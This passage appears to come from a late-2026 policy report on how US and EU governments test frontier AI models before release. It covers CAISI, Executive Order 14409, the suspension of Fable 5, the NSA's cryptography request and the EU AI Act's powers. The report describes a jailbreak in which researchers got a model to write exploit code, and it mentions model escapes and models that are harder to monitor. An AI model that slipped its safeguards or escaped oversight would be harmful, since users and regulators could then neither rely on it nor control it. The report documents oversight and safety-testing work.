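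This resembles a dual mandate, in which one body must both promote and police an industry. CAISI has no enforcement power, but it must examine the products of companies whose interests it represents abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, the testing changed less than the language, and CAISI still mainly evaluated the same three kinds of danger. CAISI also found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after the change, which suggests that an examiner with a commercial mission can be thorough, at least where its two aims do not conflict.

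They are more likely to conflict when a finding would embarrass the industry, but the centre's best-known public report reflected well on it. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the DeepSeek models were weaker on almost all of them, and 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

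CAISI was more careful. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, it called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in its measurements, and denied endorsing any model. MeriTalk also pointed out that the American models did not include xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but customers in other countries may treat CAISI's findings as advertising, which would make a good result worth less to American companies too.

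### Money and directors

Congress allocates the centre $10 million a year. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The centre is small but has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions.

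It has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he took over. Burns had moved across the country and given up his shares in Anthropic to take the job. Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration over military uses of its models.

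A rule against hiring from the companies would protect the centre from one kind of bias, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Giving up his shares was a reasonable compromise, but Burns still lost the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent head in November.

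### The reports stop

In June 2026 officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put a new executive order into effect. The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and other security bodies a central role in judging models' cyber abilities, and made the benchmarking classified. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, said the White House also told CAISI to remove its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI kept testing models internally.

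Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He accepted that the NSA should handle national security threats and wanted it to work with CAISI. Khanna (2026), a Democrat in the House of Representatives, asked the commerce secretary to justify the removal of directors and the blocking of reports. He was also concerned that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's own AI Action Plan it was supposed to study them and publish the results as appropriate.

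CAISI has still published some work. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the name the centre took in October, also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Both are Chinese models that anyone can download, so CAISI could examine them without any company's agreement. NIST has also asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

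The halt in publishing results removed one of American developers' rewards for taking part, because they can't show customers a good result that stays secret. Customers lose more than developers, who still get private advice about flaws.

OpenAI has lobbied to protect CAISI, and in June called for it to have more money and responsibility. The 2025 collaborations give OpenAI an obvious reason to value CAISI's work. But companies also worried that security officials might judge a model risky and delay its release, and CAISI has no power to delay releases. OpenAI may therefore support CAISI because it is a good tester, because it is the least threatening one available, or both.

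### Closer to the White House

According to the Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026), officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of the summer give them a strong argument. Transformer reported that CAISI was only marginally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall was briefed on the Anthropic models' abilities and attended technical meetings, but people with direct access to the president made the decisions. Nobody in the government was legally required to listen to CAISI, so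 its expertise had little influence without access to the White House.

Britain's experience gives some support to this view. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and AISI's findings influence other parts of government, though the institute has no more formal power than CAISI.

Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Political pressure could also work against a company that the administration dislikes. The White House removed Burns during its dispute with Anthropic, and if it also supervised the tests, a bad result for Claude might look like retaliation even if it was accurate. Companies that hand over unprotected models and lists of known weaknesses might then become more cautious about what they share. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued to the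 Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for secret national security decisions, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

A testing body's closeness to government is more dangerous when it needs permission to publish, as the comparison with Britain helps to show. AISI told the prime minister about its Zero Energy results before publishing them, but it did publish them and named the models. CAISSI has a temporary director and needs the administration's consent to publish, so if an official asked it to soften a finding, the public would probably never find out. Because its reporting is informal, there may also be no written rule about who can change its findings.

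Congress could reduce this danger by establishing the centre in law. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its current duties into statute, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some legislators have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because a department whose main purpose is economic growth may not always put safety first. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire these auditors but would not have to follow their recommendations.

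Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the smaller increase would let the centre do roughly what it does now, but slightly more and slightly better. A statute would make it harder for an administration to dismantle the centre, but the first bill would keep the testing agreements voluntary, so companies could still decide which models to submit.

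## The United States in 2026: early access becomes a condition of release

Under their agreements with CAISI, American companies could choose which models the government tested and could release them regardless of the results. In the summer of 2026, without any new law, the government forced one developer to withdraw its best model and got another to hold back its own.

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Until then the Trump administration had resisted most AI regulation. On its first day it had revoked President Biden's AI order, which required companies to share safety test results with the government. By the spring, officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a new order. An early, unsigned draft would have made review before release mandatory,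 according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the final version on 2 June, and it was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defence against hackers. Section 2 requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. Fixes take time, which helps explain why the government wanted to see models early.

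Section 3 sets out the review, which the agencies had 60 days to design. Under section 3(a) they must develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American government systems, makes this determination after consulting the White House and other agencies. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, interprets this as giving the director the final say over individual models too. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Because the benchmark measures hacking skill, a model dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

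Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure, which the order leaves the agencies to work out.

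The order allows at most 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft that Trump declined to sign in May. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that the EU Code suggests for most evaluations. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, but the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that wanted a legally binding promise of confidentiality would need a separate contract or some other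 law.

Industry's first response was fairly warm. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade body, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. On 8 June, Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Events over the next two weeks supported that objection.

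### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An export order could apply inside the country because American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as an export.

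Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to Hellard's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the issue with officials, though as a concern about frontier models in general.

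The government never published its reasons, so they have to be inferred. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quoted an anonymous senior White House official who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after spending hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. According to Anthropic, the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If officials learnt that someone had bypassed the safeguards within three days of launch, they might reasonably have been unwilling to leave the model on sale until they knew how large the gap was.

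Industry and government had also never agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify intervention. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a standard might have made export controls unnecessary (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter had not described the security concern in any detail, and officials had given only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that if products were generally withdrawn over findings this small, nearly all new releases would stop. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process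 that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's later tests supported its technical argument. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were not independent, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. The results show that this finding gave attackers nothing new, but they don't rule out a more serious one later, the possibility that presumably worried officials. By 30 June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

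The order is harder to defend as a remedy, because it did not restrict Americans and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. The Atlantic Council points out that export controls on AI normally forbid a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and that Commerce named none here. The government probably used export law simply because it was the fastest power available.

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had also worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic had done nearly everything the new order asked for, but it still lost the product three days after release. Early access had given the government information without assuring Anthropic that the model could stay on the market.

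### The terms of return

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing to Anthropic that its work with officials had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

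In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council notes that Commerce often explains its export restrictions in the Federal Register. The department negotiated this agreement privately, however, so the next company has no guide to what will satisfy officials.

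Anthropic also published its own commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work beside the testers. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly, join the Treasury's clearinghouse and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The computing power should allow better tests, because finding rare behaviour takes many runs. It would also make the testers depend on the company for computing power as well as models.

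Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the technique only unlocked routine defensive work, the change reduced the risk very little and made the model slightly less useful to people who repair software.

The episode led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to begin drafting the missing standard, a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low for capability. It might score higher for ease of use, since it required little more than a request to read some code. The scale would have given both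 sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June, although the companies drafting it have an obvious interest in where the threshold for government action falls.

### GPT-5.6 waits for permission

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

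Altman afterwards called the process "very productive" and expected it to go better next time. OpenAI still needed the goodwill of the officials he was praising, so his comment is weak evidence of how well the process worked. The delay was modest, at about two weeks.

The government gave OpenAI no order, but a request can be enough, as the earlier example of a company whose model earns $20 million a day shows. A 14-day delay costs that company at most $280 million, while a 19-day shutdown costs it $380 million in sales. Counting only sales, it should accept the delay if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 74%. But a shutdown also drives away customers who build products on the model. If that brings the total loss to $1 billion, the company should accept the delay if it thinks the chance is above 28%. The threshold would be lower still, because partners pay for the preview and some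 of the delayed sales arrive later. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, a cautious executive could easily have put the chance that high.

### The secret framework

The framework was due on 1 August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

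Keeping the review framework secret gives large laboratories an advantage. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large laboratory that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a small developer may not learn that the rules apply to its model until an official calls. Stigler thought established firms seek this kind of advantage from regulation, though here the government may have created it without being asked.

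The text was still secret when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain had just faced the second problem, when Washington asked companies to let American agencies test models before AISI did.

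Intelligence officials meanwhile took a larger role. On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). In December *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The report does not name the models or its sources, so outsiders can't tell whether it describes formal refusals, requests like the one to OpenAI, or the two cases already known.

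### Licensing without a law

A licensing system forbids an activity unless the government permits it. No American law forbids releasing an AI model without permission, and the order disclaims any such requirement. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration achieves the same effect by setting the standards a model must meet, influencing who gets it early and deciding when the public may have it, although none of these steps amounts to licensing on its own. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that an executive order can't impose new duties on companies unless it uses a power that Congress has already granted. The framework therefore depends on companies concluding that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

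The administration can reply that both companies kept the final decision, and that OpenAI could have refused. The calculation of what a shutdown would cost suggests that this freedom meant little in June. It may mean more if the government goes a year without another shutdown.

A licence would give a company a document, known conditions to meet and, usually, a way to challenge a refusal. The voluntary review provides none of these, and Fable 5 showed that earlier cooperation does not rule out a later withdrawal. Companies that complete the review also have little to show their customers. De Mooy suggests that the government could encourage participation by letting companies state that a model had completed the 30-day review. Such a statement would mean more to a bank or hospital if the standard behind it were public.

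Critics also fear favouritism. The left-leaning Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which a president gives one political party's organisation early access to a new model before an election, or clears a company in which his family has invested while holding up its rival. Nobody has shown that either has happened. When Trump signed the order, Tom's Hardware reported a similar warning from Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who said the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

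Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use its models. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That label, usually reserved for foreign adversaries, bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, so when the Commerce Department acted in June, the government was both fighting the company in court and testing its models under a cooperative agreement.

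The evidence that the June order was retaliation is circumstantial. Anthropic called the order a probable misunderstanding, and Commerce reversed it within three weeks. OpenAI, which had no quarrel with the Pentagon like Anthropic's, received gentler treatment, but its model was not yet public, so officials did not need an emergency order. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Outsiders, including the next company deciding how much to disclose, can't tell a security judgement from a punishment when the government does not publish its reasons.

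### Review that critics could accept

Several of the sharpest critics object to how officials have reviewed models before release, not to the idea of such reviews. De Mooy accepts them because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. The table compares De Mooy's five questions with practice in 2026.

| Question | What De Mooy proposes | Practice in 2026 |
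|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Public categories of capability and a public standard of evidence | A classified benchmark, with the decision left to the NSA director |
| How long can review last? | A maximum period, then release by default | Up to 30 days, with no defined start and no stated consequence when time runs out |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | About 100 approved organisations and no published criteria |
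| How can a developer object? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | A directive to Anthropic without details of the concern |
| What does the public learn? | Yearly statistics, and prompt notice of any restriction | An unpublished framework, and an instruction to CAISI to stop publishing assessments |

The government's best argument for secrecy is that developers would learn how to pass a published test and attackers would learn what to look for. It could avoid this by publishing the threshold for review but not the test, as it has done for decades with export rules for encryption and computer hardware. Those rules state the thresholds at which a product needs a licence, such as the length of an encryption key, while the methods of assessment remain classified. An official could announce that a model needs review if it can break into a defended network unaided, without revealing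 which network the NSA uses for the test.

In June, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the order, which was not enough time to build a system for checking nationality. With a few days' notice, it might have kept its American customers connected, as the order allowed. But notice would defeat the purpose in a real emergency, when a dangerous jailbreak was already spreading. For emergency orders, the Atlantic Council instead proposes requiring officials to produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm before ordering a suspension, and to send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

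The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to an enforcement order, which could undermine the testing agreements. The June case lends some support to this concern, which is another instance of the commitment problem. Amazon's researchers did what responsible testers should do, and the result was a worldwide shutdown. The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model may be more careful about which officials it tells. The Atlantic Council therefore wants review thresholds that do not depend on what firms volunteer.

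### The cryptography request

In late 2026 the government's interest moved from releases to research. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematical problems underlying encryption, which keeps payments and messages private. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

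The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request. VandeHei later wrote that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

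Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping with new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as a sign that the work was continuing.

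The NSA's reported request is reasonable, because a method for breaking widely used encryption is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if the model that found it never goes on sale, and every extra person who knows the method adds to the risk of theft. The companies are also right that secrecy helps only until somebody else makes the discovery. Safety depends on how quickly everyone changes their encryption, and early disclosure plainly helped with this. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and called for faster upgrades, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

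This is probably the best result that private cooperation produced in 2026, and VandeHei calls it "smart, proactive thinking". But the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American communications, so a small research team that coordinates with the agency would give it early knowledge of weaknesses it might rather use than see repaired. There is no evidence that it has held anything back for this reason. However, the executive order covers the release of models, not research, and no published rule covers how the agency should handle a conflict between its two roles.

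### What Congress might write down

The companies now ask for binding rules. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the authority to halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use its latest model to train the next one. Anthropic had just delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. A rule that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of delaying alone, which is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

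David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and small developers can't (Axios, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The objection is stronger against rules that apply to every model, including the small custom ones that businesses build for themselves, than against rules limited to frontier models. A secret framework that only large companies have read also favours those companies.

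The draft Great American AI Act would apply only to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Unlike with the NSA's benchmark, a developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross this threshold. De Mooy warns that the threshold is only a rough screen, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation, and further training after the main run can add dangerous skills without crossing the threshold. De Mooy would combine a threshold of this kind with tests for dangerous capabilities and a power to update the criteria.

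Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at wider rules. The center wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

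There is also disagreement about who should do the testing. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the best models. The Atlantic Council would put CAISI in charge, because a standards body working under public agreements is easier to scrutinise. Commerce's export officials could then restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. CAISI showed with ChatGPT Agent that it can find serious flaws, but it could not review every major release on its present budget. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year just to carry out the administration's existing AI plan.

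Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, though as of early December Congress had passed none of these bills. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that a statute could not stop a future administration from acting differently. But a statute would give a company in Anthropic's position a published standard to cite, and a court something to enforce.

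## Access required by law: the European Union and China

In the summer of 2026, American developers had to guess what their government would do, because it had published no rule. The European Union has published rules in its AI Act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model and order it off the European market. A developer can avoid these rules, which also bind its competitors, only by leaving that market. China requires a company to pass a government review before it opens a generative AI service to the public.

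### The EU's powers, in order

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, delayed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as EU Reporter (2025) explained. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the draft Great American AI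 Act.

The Commission acts through its AI Office and normally begins by requesting documents. Under Article 91 of the Act (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024), it can ask for the technical documentation that the Act already requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect wrongdoing. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, and the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to send a request.

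Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, which shows no Omnibus amendments to this provision, the office may do so only when the company's documents were not enough to judge whether it complied, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. In an urgent case, the office can use the second ground to evaluate the model without first requesting documents. The Commission must give its reasons for wanting access, set a deadline and state the fines for refusal.

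The Act mentions only access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the European Commission ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs, and any access that the company's own employees have. This is at least as deep as AL3, the fullest level in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the testers do, whereas outside evaluators who work by agreement can only request this.

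The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or money with the developer, and whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know the work best, because organisations such as METR learnt it by testing models for the companies. A company can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

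Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, but the company need not have broken any rule. If the company offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

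The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the company broke the Act. This resembles the American order against Fable 5, but the Commission has to find a probable infringement and adopt a decision that the company can challenge in the EU's courts.

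Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a company that deliberately or negligently breaks the Act's rules on these models, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access or ignores a corrective measure. The company first receives the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

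Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales (0.03 × 365). For a developer earning $20 million a day, the maximum fine would be $219 million, less than the $280 million cost of a two-week delay. A company that thought only about money might therefore pay the fine rather than hold back a model, if the regulator could not also order the model's withdrawal.

### What the Code of Practice asks of signatories

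The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but does not clearly oblige them to use outsiders. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a new model. A company is exempt if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed. It is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

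Evaluators should get enough access for their tests, including, where appropriate, the model's internals, its raw reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. After release, the company should also give some independent researchers free access to study systemic risks. It promises not to take legal action against those who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. METR had no such safe harbour when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions.

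By the time it releases a model, the company sends the AI Office a report on it, with the outside evaluators' reports attached or an explanation of why there are none. The weak point is that the company chooses the evaluators and makes the first judgement on whether an exception applies. The Code also leaves the meaning of words such as "qualified" and "adequate" open. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on "qualified", and the Office has invited experts to another on evaluators embedded in companies.

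In return, signatories get what EU Reporter described as a reduced burden and more legal certainty. They can follow the Code to show that they comply, while other companies have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

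### The first four months

The AI Office began holding informal talks with companies, called technical compliance dialogues, in 2025, before it made any demands. In its published answers to companies, the European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says it expects to continue them after August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, calls its approach before August very cooperative.

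The first formal requests followed on 24 August, according to Mätzler, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 others received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered protection against theft of the model by people or other AI systems, and monitoring after release. They also covered outside testing, including what access evaluators got and what the company did about their recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*.

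That last question covers information missing from the American record, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed any government suggestions it had rejected in 2025. A company that now gives the Commission an incomplete answer risks a fine. Virkkunen added that the Commission had sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, because good evaluations require expertise and enough time.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, including how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The replies arrived on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to anonymous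 sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. By early December it had announced no fine and no evaluation under Article 92.

Any case would depend on whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The official's reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but would give it little influence over the tests that might have prevented one. Article 55 gives some support to a broader reading, since it requires developers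 to assess risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its use.

### Thirty-six officials

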